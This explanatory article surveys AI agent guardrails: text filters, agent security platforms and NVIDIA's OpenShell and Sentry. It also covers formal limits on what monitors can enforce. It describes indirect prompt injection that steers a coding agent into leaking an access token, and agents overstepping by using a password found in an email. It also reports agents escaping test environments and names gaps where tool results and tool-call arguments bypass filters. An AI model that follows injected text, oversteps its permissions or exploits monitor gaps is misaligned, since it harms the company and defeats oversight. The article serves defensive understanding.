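# Guardrails from chipmakers and agent security platforms: what they can and cannot guarantee

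## The products, and the threats they are sold against

AI security vendors use the word *guardrail* for a component, separate from a model's own training, that checks or limits the model's inputs, outputs or actions. A model's developer also trains it to refuse certain requests. A business that builds on the model has little say in that training, but it can buy or install guardrails itself. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell them alongside the models on their clouds, and network security companies such as Cisco and Palo Alto Networks sell them as an extension of their existing business. NVIDIA, the dominant supplier of AI processors, has published guardrail software since 2023 and began building such controls into its hardware in 2026.

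The early products were for chatbots, where a failure usually produces bad text, but the newer ones are for agents, which can delete a database or leak a password when they fail.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so some of its output becomes actions, such as reading a file, running a program, or sending a message. The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model its context, carries out the tool calls the model writes, and returns the results.

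A small software company might use a coding agent that reads its support mailbox and public code repositories, where strangers can post comments and bug reports. The agent's credentials include an access token for the company's private code. It is also allowed to connect to a code-hosting site so that it can fetch libraries and upload finished work.

A developer asks this agent to fix a bug that customers have reported. The harness builds a context from the company's standing instructions, the developer's request and a description of each available tool. The model responds with a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox. The harness runs the search and adds the emails to the context. The model then uses this longer context to write its next call, perhaps to open a discussion in a public repository. The loop continues as the agent edits files, runs tests and uploads the fix. It may take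 hundreds of steps, and a person may look at very few of them.

Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in November 2024. A program called an MCP server connects the harness to a service such as a mailbox, a database or a code-hosting site. When the harness connects, the server sends a list of its tools, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it expects. The harness copies this list into the model's context. When the model writes a call, the harness passes it to the server and adds the result to the context. With MCP, a company doesn't have to write a new connector for every service, but text from whoever runs the server enters the model's context, both as tool descriptions and as results.

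The model receives all of this material, including the developer's request, a customer's email and a stranger's comment, as one sequence of text. A harness can label each passage with its origin, and model developers train their models to give weight to the labels, but this learned behaviour can fail. Such a failure can do damage because a tool call prompted by a stranger's comment runs with the same access token as one the developer wanted.

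### Four threats

An attacker may address the agent directly. Suppose the company connects the coding agent to a chat window on its website so that customers can report bugs. A visitor types a message designed to make the agent disregard the company's instructions and display private code. This is direct prompt injection, in which the model treats text as instructions even though the person who wrote it has no authority to give them. A jailbreak also arrives in the user's input, but it is worded to make the model provide something its developer has trained or told it to refuse, such as working malware.

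In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that an agent reads while working. For example, a stranger comments on a public repository or writes to a company's support address, and the agent treats part of that text as an instruction to find an access token and post it elsewhere. The attacker does not need an account with the company. The attack can also succeed without anyone there doing anything wrong, and a developer who asked the agent to fix a bug may never see the comment.

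A customer's own users can misuse the agent without any outsider being involved. For example, an employee who is about to leave might ask the agent to copy the company's private repositories to a personal account on the code-hosting site. The employee has a valid login and makes the request in plain language. They may use a jailbreak if the model would otherwise refuse, but often the wording contains no trick for a filter to recognise.

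Finally, an agent can overstep while pursuing a legitimate task. For example, an agent asked to make tests pass might lack permission to change the test server, find an administrator's password in an old email and use it. NVIDIA calls this "agent drift". *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026) reports that the company attributes it to ambiguous prompts, policy restrictions, bugs, missing tools and long-running tasks. Because guardrails impose policy restrictions, they may themselves prompt an agent to look for another way to finish its task. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has also warned that rapid autonomous activity can make unexpected behaviour harder to detect, according to *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026).

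These distinctions matter to a buyer because a product that reads text can detect a threat only if the text contains something suspicious, as it does in injection and jailbreaks. A departing employee's request may look like any other, and an agent may overstep without having received any hostile input, which leaves only its action to check.

### Where the products sit

The products on the market occupy four positions around an agent like the one in the example.

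| Position | What it checks | Products | Threats it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter, on the way into and out of the model | Prompts, documents and replies | NeMo Guardrails, Microsoft Prompt Shields, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Google Model Armor, Meta's Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, Lakera Guard | Jailbreaks, direct and indirect injection, some misuse |
| Agent security platform, across a company's systems | Which agents exist, what they may reach, what they do | Cisco AI Defense, Palo Alto Networks Prisma AIRS, CrowdStrike Falcon AIDR, Zenity | All four, in varying depth |
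| Runtime, around the agent's process | Requests for files, programs, hosts and credentials | NVIDIA OpenShell | Overstepping, and the consequences of a successful injection |
| Hardware monitor, on a separate processor | Traffic between the agent, the model and its tools | NVIDIA Sentry | The same, where the software around the agent fails |

Text filters are the oldest and most crowded group. Most are classifiers that label a passage as acceptable or unacceptable. Microsoft's Prompt Shields checks user input and third-party documents separately, which matches the distinction between direct and indirect injection. Amazon's and Google's services detect attacks and also filter other content, such as personal data. Anyone can download Meta's guard models. Llama Guard classifies harmful content, while the smaller Prompt Guard checks for injections and jailbreaks. Lakera, a Swiss start-up, built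 its business on this kind of filter, and the security company Check Point announced in September 2025 that it would buy Lakera.

NeMo Guardrails fits this group only loosely, because it is a framework for running several checks around a model. Developers can use NVIDIA's own classifiers in it or someone else's. NVIDIA says the checks it can run on user input and model output include content moderation, personal information detection, topic relevance and jailbreak detection.

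Agent security platforms grew out of a different worry, that large companies do not know how many agents their staff have set up or what those agents can access. A typical platform finds the agents, lists their permissions, tests them with simulated attacks and monitors them as they run, and it often includes a text filter. Established security companies entered the market through acquisitions. Cisco acquired Robust Intelligence in 2024 and launched AI Defense in January 2025. Palo Alto Networks launched Prisma AIRS in April 2025 and bought Protect AI the same year, and CrowdStrike bought Pangea. Zenity, a start-up founded in 2021, first secured applications that office staff build with little or no code, and turned to agents later. Microsoft has built similar functions into Copilot Studio, its product for making agents. TechInformed described controls over which services an agent may connect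 to, and a later addition that lets outside monitoring systems evaluate an agent's behaviour while it runs.

A runtime such as OpenShell deals more with what an agent does than with what a text means. It runs the agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the machine and the network, and allows or refuses each action according to a written policy. The policy would name the folders the coding agent may write to and the hosts it may contact. Sentry applies checks from outside the computer the agent runs on. It runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU), which is a processor on the network card that handles traffic and security separately from the host computer.

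AMD, Intel and Qualcomm do not appear to sell a comparable pairing of agent runtime and hardware monitor, but they do sell components for one. AMD and Intel make their own network processors, and their server chips can isolate a virtual machine so that even the host's operator cannot read its memory. Many Qualcomm chips for phones and laptops include a protected area for sensitive code. Such isolation mostly protects a workload from the machine around it, but an agent monitor has to protect everything else from the workload. Mascellino reported that customers can extend NVIDIA's OpenShell software to processors from Arm and Intel.

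The companies in the table are partners as well as rivals. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, pointed out that NVIDIA has for years had security products that serve as platforms for other companies' software. These include the BlueField processors and a threat-detection framework called Morpheus, and the companies that build on them include Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and Fortinet. NVIDIA now names the same security companies as partners in its announcements about agents.

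### NVIDIA's products, 2023 to 2026

NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails as open-source software on 25 April 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots*, 25 April 2023). *Right on Track*, Cohen's launch post, described three kinds of boundary that a developer could set. Topical guardrails keep an application on its subject, so that a customer service assistant does not answer questions about the weather. Safety guardrails filter unwanted language and can require the application to refer only to credible sources. Security guardrails allow an application to connect only to outside services known to be safe. They are a distant precursor of OpenShell's policies because they limit what a program can do, although they belong to a toolkit inside the application. Cohen called building good guardrails "a hard problem" that would need much further research.

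SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia releases microservices to safeguard AI agents* (2025) reported that NVIDIA released three microservices on 16 January 2025. Each is a small model that a developer can run as a separate service. One checks content safety, one keeps a conversation on approved topics and one detects jailbreaks. NVIDIA trained the content safety model on more than 35,000 human-labelled samples. The company promoted the microservices as protection for agents, but its examples were mostly of customer service, and all three models deal with what is said in a conversation. It also recommended Garak, its open-source scanner, which tests an application for weaknesses such as data leaks and prompt injection before deployment.

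The move from conversation to action came in March 2026, when NVIDIA launched NemoClaw at its conference in San Jose. NemoClaw was made for OpenClaw, a program that had become popular by then. GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces NemoClaw for the OpenClaw community* described OpenClaw as an open-source framework that runs on a person's own computer and lets an AI model act on that person's behalf. NemoClaw installs NVIDIA's Nemotron models and the new OpenShell runtime around OpenClaw with a single command. TechInformed reported that it also includes a privacy router, which lets an agent that normally uses local models call on more powerful ones in the cloud. OpenShell was at an early stage, and NVIDIA described it as a preview.

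NemoClaw and OpenShell are easy to confuse, partly because NVIDIA has since changed what it means by NemoClaw. The name now refers to a collection of blueprints, each of which combines a model, a harness, tools and a runtime into a working agent. OpenClaw is one of several harnesses available. OpenShell is the runtime in the package and enforces limits on what the agent can reach. A company can use OpenShell without NemoClaw.

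On 1 June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was working with Microsoft on support for personal agents in Windows, and that Canonical and Red Hat, which distribute versions of Linux, were integrating its OpenShell runtime. That summer it also helped to start the Open Secure AI Alliance, which aims to create an open set of defences for agents. The alliance had 37 founding partners, including Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) noted that the alliance had announced no integrated platform, reference architecture or release schedule.

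NVIDIA launched the Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which agents escaped from test environments. *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) linked the launch to intrusions by OpenAI's agents into the model-hosting company Hugging Face and into Australian government systems. NVIDIA (2026) blamed a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions rather than any single new capability. It drew a comparison with the web, which became safe for commerce once browsers stopped trusting the code in web pages and confined each page to a sandbox.

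The platform combines OpenShell, which NVIDIA by then called broadly available, with Sentry, which was new. The software is free and open source. Sentry, the hardware monitor, is optional and requires NVIDIA's BlueField-4 processors.

The OpenShell Reference Architecture followed on 21 October. A reference architecture is a recommended design for a whole installation, and this one assigns each part of an agent to an NVIDIA product. The model runs on Vera Rubin systems, the harness on Vera processors inside OpenShell, and Sentry on BlueField. *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, 2026) quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that agents can "think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField". The design also covers smaller machines, down to laptops, and can run on Linux, Windows and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

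In its most recent announcement, on 1 December 2026, NVIDIA listed OpenShell's adopters and reported that six security vendors, including CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, had seen their safety and security models run up to 20 times faster on its Groq 3 LPX hardware than on existing systems. Speed has some bearing on safety, because customers will be tempted to switch off a check that delays every step of an agent's work. But the figure does not measure how many attacks the models catch.

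### Who has adopted them

Mascellino reported that more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Microsoft, SAP and Salesforce, were "working with" NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform at its launch. Abinaya wrote that they "back" it. Neither word implies that a company runs its agents on the platform. Gibson's list of model builders, which includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, is even weaker evidence of this, since it only establishes that customers can run those companies' agents on OpenShell. Check Point, Red Hat and SUSE each confirmed their involvement in their own announcements.

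Named users of NeMo Guardrails have spoken about it themselves, though in NVIDIA's own January 2025 post. Executives at Amdocs, which supplies software to telephone companies, and Cerence AI, which makes assistants for cars, described building it into their products. Chandhu Nair, a senior vice president at the retailer Lowe's, referred to "our recent deployments".

Most of the evidence for OpenShell concerns its integration into other companies' products. NVIDIA says that SAP embeds the runtime in its Business AI Platform and that SAP's engineers contribute to the code. Red Hat also contributes, according to GamesBeat's *Enterprise software companies partner to use Nvidia Agent Toolkit*. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack, its messaging service, so people can approve or reject an agent's requests for more permissions.

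The 1 December list goes further and uses the word "adopted" for CrowdStrike, Databricks, EY, IBM, Nous Research, Palantir, Perplexity, Rockwell Automation, ServiceNow and Skild AI. For at least two of these companies, the word overstates what had shipped. On the same day, Delgado (2026) wrote on NVIDIA's blog, in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*, that OpenShell "is coming to" Perplexity's Portable Computer and to Arc, ServiceNow's desktop agent. GamesBeat had described Arc as an agent that ServiceNow had already secured with OpenShell. A place on the list therefore shows that a company has committed to the runtime in some form, but not how many of its agents run inside OpenShell today or how much their policies allow them to do.

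## What it takes to guarantee anything about an AI agent

A guarantee consists of a property, a threat model and a set of conditions. The property is the statement that should hold, such as "the coding agent never connects to a host outside this list". The threat model describes who might try to break the property and what they can do, such as a stranger who can write to the support mailbox but has no login. The conditions are whatever else must be true, for example that the operating system has no flaw the agent can exploit. A vendor's claim to "block prompt injection" gives only a vague property, without a threat model or conditions.

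The cautious threat model for agents treats the AI model as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, assumes that an agent may propose any action, whether because an attacker has steered it, it has made a mistake or its goals are wrong. A guarantee that holds under this assumption doesn't depend on which model a customer uses.

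### Four kinds of assurance

A content filter's detection rate comes from running it on a sample of inputs and counting how many attacks it flags. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out failures. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a planted instruction in ten trials, and the model refused to follow it every time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten trials, this chance falls to 5% when p is 26%, so the result is good evidence only that the failure rate is below 26%. In a different test, 80 clean trials lowered the bound to 3.7%.

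That arithmetic holds only if future inputs resemble the sample, and an attacker looks for inputs that don't. Ray (2026) showed in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a threshold calibrated on untampered examples does not keep its error rate once an attacker can alter what the filter reads. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) noted in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that if a monitor correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. One successful attack does not refute a claimed rate of 99%, because that takes a fresh sample with a clearly different rate. The claim can therefore be true and still offer little reassurance to a company for which one leaked token is a disaster.

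An enforced rule supports a stronger claim. A runtime control checks every action against a fixed rule and refuses those that break it. If the rule allows connections only to listed hosts, a single connection to an unlisted host would prove the claim false. But some rules depend on a classifier. For example, a policy that forbids sending documents containing personal data needs one to identify those documents. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) notes that in such cases only the application of the rule is deterministic. The classifier's decisions still have a measured error rate.

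A policy may contain dozens of interacting rules that together permit something they shouldn't. A proof can establish that the policy stays within stated limits. Amazon's policy language Cedar has a tool for this, which *AutoCedar* (2026) uses. The tool translates two policies into logical formulas, and a solver decides whether one permits anything the other forbids. The answer covers every possible request, whereas a test suite covers a finite number. NVIDIA also offers a policy prover for OpenShell.

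A single request that the policy permits but the limit forbids would disprove the claim. A correct proof rules out any such request, but only if the software that runs matches the mathematical model. Cedar's developers proved facts about a model written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. A separately written engine makes the actual decisions, and the developers use random tests to check that it agrees with the model. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) presents a method that instead generates the enforcement code from the specification, but requires a less expressive language. The paper concludes that neither method eliminates trust and "both relocate it".

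Evidence examined after the fact can help an investigator establish what happened, but it doesn't prevent anything by itself. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a log of this kind for an agent's tool calls. The log would be unreliable if someone could alter an entry without being detected, or if an action was never recorded. Attestation, which NVIDIA's BlueField processors support, is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. The guarantee would fail if a machine produced a valid signature while running different software. A bug in the named software would not make the attestation false, because attestation only identifies the software and doesn't show that it works correctly.

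### The reference monitor

The standard test for a mechanism that enforces rules dates from 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of a panel of specialists, who worried about a malicious user with legitimate access and the ability to run any program. An AI agent that has taken instructions from a stranger is in much the same position as that user.

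The panel built its approach on the reference monitor, a check that stands between programs and everything they use. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must always run. If the coding agent can open a network connection by any route that skips the check, the rule does not hold.
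- It must be tamper-proof. The agent must not be able to edit the policy or stop the process that applies it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it meets the other two requirements.

Anderson applied them to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the program had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would not have solved the problem, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it several times. Anderson put little weight on failed attempts to break into a system, because they leave its security unknown. The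 same caution applies to an agent product that has survived a vendor's simulated attacks.

*Causality Laundering* applies the three requirements to a proxy that handles every MCP tool call. The proxy runs in a separate process from the model, and its rules have fixed meanings that developers can test one layer at a time. The proxy meets the first requirement only if the agent cannot reach outside systems by another route. *Kairos* (2026) identifies a weakness in such monitors: they see only the actions an agent declares. When the coding agent asks to run a test script, the tool call names the script, but the script may then open other files and connections. A monitor closer to the operating system can catch those.

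Indirect routes are harder to find. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face partly to a shared package service. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections, but the service could make outside requests for them.

### The trusted computing base

In security, the *trusted computing base* is everything that must work for a rule to hold. A component is "trusted" if the rule depends on it, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it. For a rule about hosts, the base includes the operating system, the sandbox, the monitor and the policy. The agent's model is outside the base, so the rule should hold however badly the model behaves. If a company has a second language model approve actions, that model becomes part of the base. Christodorescu and colleagues likened relying on such a model to building memory protection on a hardware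 feature that works only with some probability.

Even a monitor with machine-checked proofs depends on many parts that must be trusted. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, built one for coding agents. The monitor runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system and records what the command asks the operating system to do. It translates these requests into abstract actions, such as "copy" or "upload", and checks them against a policy. The changes become permanent only if the policy allows every action. The researchers proved seven properties of their policy in Lean, for sequences of abstract actions of any length. Because the proofs start from the abstract actions, the translation must be trusted, along with the operating system's kernel, the tracing software, the network proxy and Lean itself. When the researchers had an agent attack the system, they found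 gaps in the tracing, which the proofs do not cover. The attack success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

Outside services can belong to the base too. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent that may send a report only to the address listed in a company directory. An attacker who controls the directory can supply another address, and the monitor will let the report go there even though it applies its rule correctly.

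The operating system is usually the largest component. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code. Any one machine uses only part of it, but that part is still much too large for the complete analysis Anderson wanted. A sandbox that relies on Linux can be useful, but it doesn't meet his third requirement. This is one argument for moving some checks to a separate processor, as NVIDIA does with Sentry.

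### What a monitor can enforce

Some properties cannot be guaranteed even when every trusted component works. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied mechanisms that observe the steps of a single run and halt it when the next step would break the policy. They have a record of the run so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done with different inputs.

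Let Π be the set of runs that a system can produce, and let p(σ) mean that a run σ passes the monitor's test. Schneider showed that a policy has to meet three conditions before a monitor of this kind can enforce it:

- The system satisfies the policy exactly when each run passes on its own: p(σ) for every σ in Π.
- If a partial run τ fails, every continuation of τ fails too. The program might stop at τ, so the monitor cannot wait for later steps to put things right.
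- If a run fails, some finite opening part of it already fails. Otherwise there would be no moment at which to halt it.

Policies that meet these conditions are called *safety properties*, which state that some bad event never happens. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program first reads a file, and from then on halts the program if it tries to send a message.

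That small amount of memory can make a large difference. Pandey and colleagues tested an agent whose user had agreed to a limit on the total calendar details it could disclose. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, and in 20 of 60 with a guard that judged each action separately against the agent's purpose. A guard that tracked the total stopped every violation.

Information flow falls outside the class because it concerns more than one run. Whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 in a run where the user has an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 in a run where the same meeting is a confidential interview. Each offer is harmless alone, but comparing them shows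 that the secret affected the answer.

When a violation lies in the difference between two runs, a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm provably cannot detect it. Each run alone complies with the policy, so flagging either one would be a false alarm. Using a better model as the monitor doesn't help. Nine language models judged the assistant's steps one at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight never objected, and the ninth objected in three trials, compared with one for a harmless version. When shown both runs together, eight of the nine found the problem every time, and Llama-4-Maverick found it in 17 trials.

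"The agent does what the user wanted" fails for a different reason. Part of what the user wanted is for the task to get done, and halting a program can't make it finish. An agent that does nothing satisfies every rule about forbidden actions. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. After the seller takes the money, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

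Monitors can enforce somewhat more policies if they can do more than halt a program. Ray's example is a policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A monitor can enforce this by holding the payment back until the confirmation arrives, but not if it can only allow or refuse the payment. *Kairos* uses the same idea when it holds an agent's effects in a staging area before releasing them. Such monitors still examine only one run, so they cannot control information flow exactly.

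### Three properties of the coding agent

Suppose the software company wants its coding agent never to connect to an unlisted host. This is a safety property whose violation a monitor can recognise, so the company can have both an enforced rule and a proof. One of the seven properties Sistla and colleagues proved is that their policy, given a list of hosts, denies every network action outside that list, except those to local addresses and the application's own services. The guarantee is strong because it covers only which hosts the agent can reach. The company's list has to include the code-hosting site, so the agent could post private code in a stranger's repository there without breaking the rule.

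The company might therefore require that no secret leave the machine. Taken exactly, this is a question of information flow, since a public reply from the agent could reveal an unfixed security hole just by avoiding the subject. Schneider's result allows for a stricter rule that implies the one the company wants, but it would also block some harmless actions. The simplest version would cut off the network as soon as the agent reads anything secret, but then the agent couldn't upload its finished work.

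Methods that track where data came from are more selective. Tether uses one, and its proofs cover a rule that data labelled "secret" may reach only local hosts. In tests on recorded runs, it blocked all 344 attacks within its scope, which excluded runs that used databases or background processes. It also stopped 4.7% of the harmless runs, in some cases because a broad file search had opened secret files whose contents the agent may never have used. So the company can get an enforced and proven rule that approximates what it asked for, provided that somebody has labelled the secrets correctly.

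The company probably wants the agent never to act against its user's interest. This has the form of a safety property, which says that a bad event never happens, but no monitor can compute whether an action is against the user's interest. Ray gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. Software can check the facts needed to enforce a daily limit on transfers, but a ban on emailing personal information to strangers depends on a judgement about what the text contains, and that judgement will sometimes be wrong. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in another needed a language model to inspect their content. For example, an agent that writes malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about files or hosts.

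A company can define what it wants from an agent more precisely by comparing the agent with a plan. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) uses a reference agent that follows a fixed plan, and counts the real agent as insecure if injected text can get it to make a call that the reference agent could not. This gives researchers a security property to prove, but the company still has to write a plan that matches what it wants. As Shivakumar and colleagues note, a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from its policy.

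The company also has to decide whose interest counts. The departing employee who asks for a copy of the private repositories is the agent's user, and making the copy serves that user well. For a property like this, the company can get a measured error rate for the person or model making the judgement, and a log of what the agent did.

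## How content filters decide what to block

A content filter reads a piece of text and returns a verdict on it. The developer chooses which texts to send it, which model produces the verdict, and what the application does next. These choices are easy to see in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library because the developer writes them in a configuration file.

### One request through NeMo Guardrails

Suppose a customer uses the chat window on the software company's website to report that the program crashes when it exports a large file. A *rail* is a check that NeMo Guardrails runs on such a conversation, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* distinguishes five types by the stage at which they run.

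Input rails run before any model answers the customer. They can reject the message, which ends processing, or change it, for example by masking a phone number. The company might run all three of NVIDIA's safety models (content safety, topic control and jailbreak detection) at this stage.

If the application looks things up in a knowledge base, such as the program's manual, retrieval rails check the passages it finds before they enter the model's context. They can drop a passage or remove sensitive data from it.

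Dialogue rails control the path of the conversation. Developers write them in Colang, a language NVIDIA created for this purpose and introduces in *Dialog Rails*. They define the kinds of message a user may send, with examples of each, and the replies the bot may give. They then write flows that specify which reply or action follows each kind of message. The library reduces the user's message to a short standard form, such as "report a bug", and runs the matching flow, which might ask for the version number and then start the coding agent. The flow is a fixed rule, but the library has to estimate which standard form fits the user's words.

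Execution rails check the inputs and results of actions that the library runs. Before the customer sees the reply, output rails check it for harmful content, leaked personal data or claims that the evidence doesn't support.

NVIDIA lists connections to other companies' filters, including Cisco AI Defense, CrowdStrike AIDR and Meta's Llama Guard. Running several input rails at once makes the application faster, but NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* warns that rails that change the text can then cause errors, because the result depends on which finishes first.

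### When the text comes from a tool

Once the coding agent starts work on the bug, most of what its model reads comes from tools rather than the customer. NVIDIA provides a connection to LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, that runs input rails before every model call and output rails after every response. But NVIDIA documents that tool results bypass the input rails, and that the rails examine only the written content of messages, not the arguments of tool calls.

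In the running example, the agent uses a tool to fetch a stranger's email, which contains an instruction to post the company's access token. Because the email arrives through a tool, the instruction reaches the model without passing through a filter. If the model follows it, the model sends the token in the argument of another tool call, which no rail inspects either, so the filter's detection rate makes no difference to this attack.

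NVIDIA suggests checking the final reply with output rails. That protects a customer from a harmful answer, but the agent's final reply here could be a truthful statement that it has fixed the bug. Some output rails also mistakenly flag responses that contain only a tool call, because these often have no written content. NVIDIA's workaround is to turn the output rails off, which, as the company points out, also removes the remaining check.

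A newer set of tool rails, which NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* labels experimental, is off by default. These rails check that each call names a tool the developer has declared, that its arguments have the right form and that each result answers an earlier call, and they block anything malformed. They would allow a request to post a comment even if the comment contained the access token. NVIDIA states that they don't run a content-safety check on tool results. A typo in a rail's name can make the library fall back to its older engine, which doesn't run the tool rails. By default, the only sign of this is a warning in the log.

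The name of the "injection detection" feature in NVIDIA's *Agentic Security* could mislead a buyer. The feature looks for code injection and similar attacks, such as database commands hidden in a model's output, but not for prompt injection. It is a useful check on what a model passes to other software, and it uses output rails only, according to NVIDIA's *Detecting Injection Attacks with Guardrails*.

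Developers can close the gap themselves. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a service that checks retrieved text or tool data sent by an application, without requesting a reply from a model. The harness would have to send every email to this service before adding it to the context.

The cloud providers' filters leave much the same work to the customer. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, calls the parameters of a tool call "the gap model-level guardrails don't cover". It advises developers who use Bedrock Guardrails to add a check that runs before each tool call and can cancel it, and another that checks what the tool returns. Microsoft's Prompt Shields can assess only the documents that an application submits, and Google's Model Armor can screen only the prompts and replies that an application sends it. A company that buys one of these services therefore still needs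 to find out which of its agent's texts pass through the filter.

### Three designs

The smallest filters are classifiers, which assign a label and write no text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. ProtectAI's detector uses DeBERTa, a language model of the kind that researchers adapt for classification. Such a model produces one raw number for each label. If *a* is the number for "malicious" and *b* the number for "benign", a standard formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

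s = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

When the two numbers are equal, the score is 0.5. It rises towards 1 as *a* pulls ahead.

NVIDIA's jailbreak detector, *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, uses an embedding model to convert text into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. A random forest, which combines the results of many simple decision trees, then returns a label and a score. NVIDIA trained the detector on public collections of jailbreaks and harmless prompts and validated it on English prompts, so its stated error rates may not hold for other languages.

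A larger safety model gives its result in words. NVIDIA made *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-content-safety* by further training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on annotated prompts and responses. The model receives an instruction, a list of 23 categories and the conversation to check. It labels the user's message "safe" or "unsafe", does the same for any reply, and lists the categories violated. Meta's Llama Guard 4 works similarly. A company can add its own categories by describing them in the prompt, which is an advantage over a small classifier.

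NVIDIA's list covers malware, fraud and privacy but has no category for prompt injection. The stranger's email about the access token might count as a privacy violation, or it might not fit any category. NVIDIA's topic control model, *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control*, is narrower and can't replace an injection detector either. It labels the last user message "on-topic" or "off-topic" according to the developer's written instructions. NVIDIA trained it on conversations in nine domains, including banking and computer troubleshooting, and restricts its use to moderating task-oriented dialogue.

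Vendors also replace these models quickly. In October 2025 NVIDIA's catalogue described *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* as the company's leading multilingual safety model, supporting nine languages. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 Overview* now lists the packaged version as no longer supported. The newer *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) is built on a smaller Google model and accepts images and custom policies. A customer who switches has to measure the error rates again, because the old model's results are a poor guide to the new one's.

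The third design uses a general language model as a judge and needs no special training. In NeMo Guardrails' self-check, the developer writes a policy in ordinary language. The library places the user's message below the policy and asks the model whether to block it, yes or no. The developer can easily change the filter by editing the policy, but the filter's verdicts depend heavily on how the policy is worded.

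*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) uses a test on medical notes to show how heavily a model's decisions depend on the wording of the question. When asked whether a patient needed "immediate care", models were supposed to answer yes only for patients in mortal danger, but they also did so for most patients who were urgent but not in mortal danger. Stating this boundary explicitly in the question raised the accuracy of five models by 15 to 25 percentage points. The sample policy in NVIDIA's documentation forbids messages that contain "harmful data", a term at least as vague as "immediate care".

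Judges can also be slow, depending on how much they write. Delaunay timed the general model Qwen3.5-4B on a single consumer graphics card. It took about 0.1 seconds to give a one-token answer (a token is a word or part of one) and one second to give a short structured answer. When the model reasoned in writing first, a typical check took nearly 29 seconds. At that speed, checking each step of an agent's 200-step task once would add more than an hour and a half.

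Delaunay's audit focused on a newer hybrid called a decision model. Like a judge, it takes a written question, but it returns a probability for each permitted answer in a single pass, without generating text. Several companies, including Cloudflare and Together AI, have released open versions, which developers can use to screen prompts or authorise tool calls.

### Scores and thresholds

When a filter returns a score s, the application blocks the text if s ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold that often defaults to 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless texts, as this table illustrates with invented scores for the running example.

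| Text | Attack? | Invented score | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer says the export button does nothing | No | 0.02 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| A customer pastes an error log full of commands | No | 0.41 | Block | Allow | Allow |
| A security researcher emails a warning about prompt injection | No | 0.63 | Block | Block | Allow |
| A comment politely asks for the access token | Yes | 0.35 | Block | Allow | Allow |
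| An email contains an instruction inside a quoted thread | Yes | 0.58 | Block | Block | Allow |
| A visitor orders the agent to ignore its instructions | Yes | 0.97 | Block | Block | Block |
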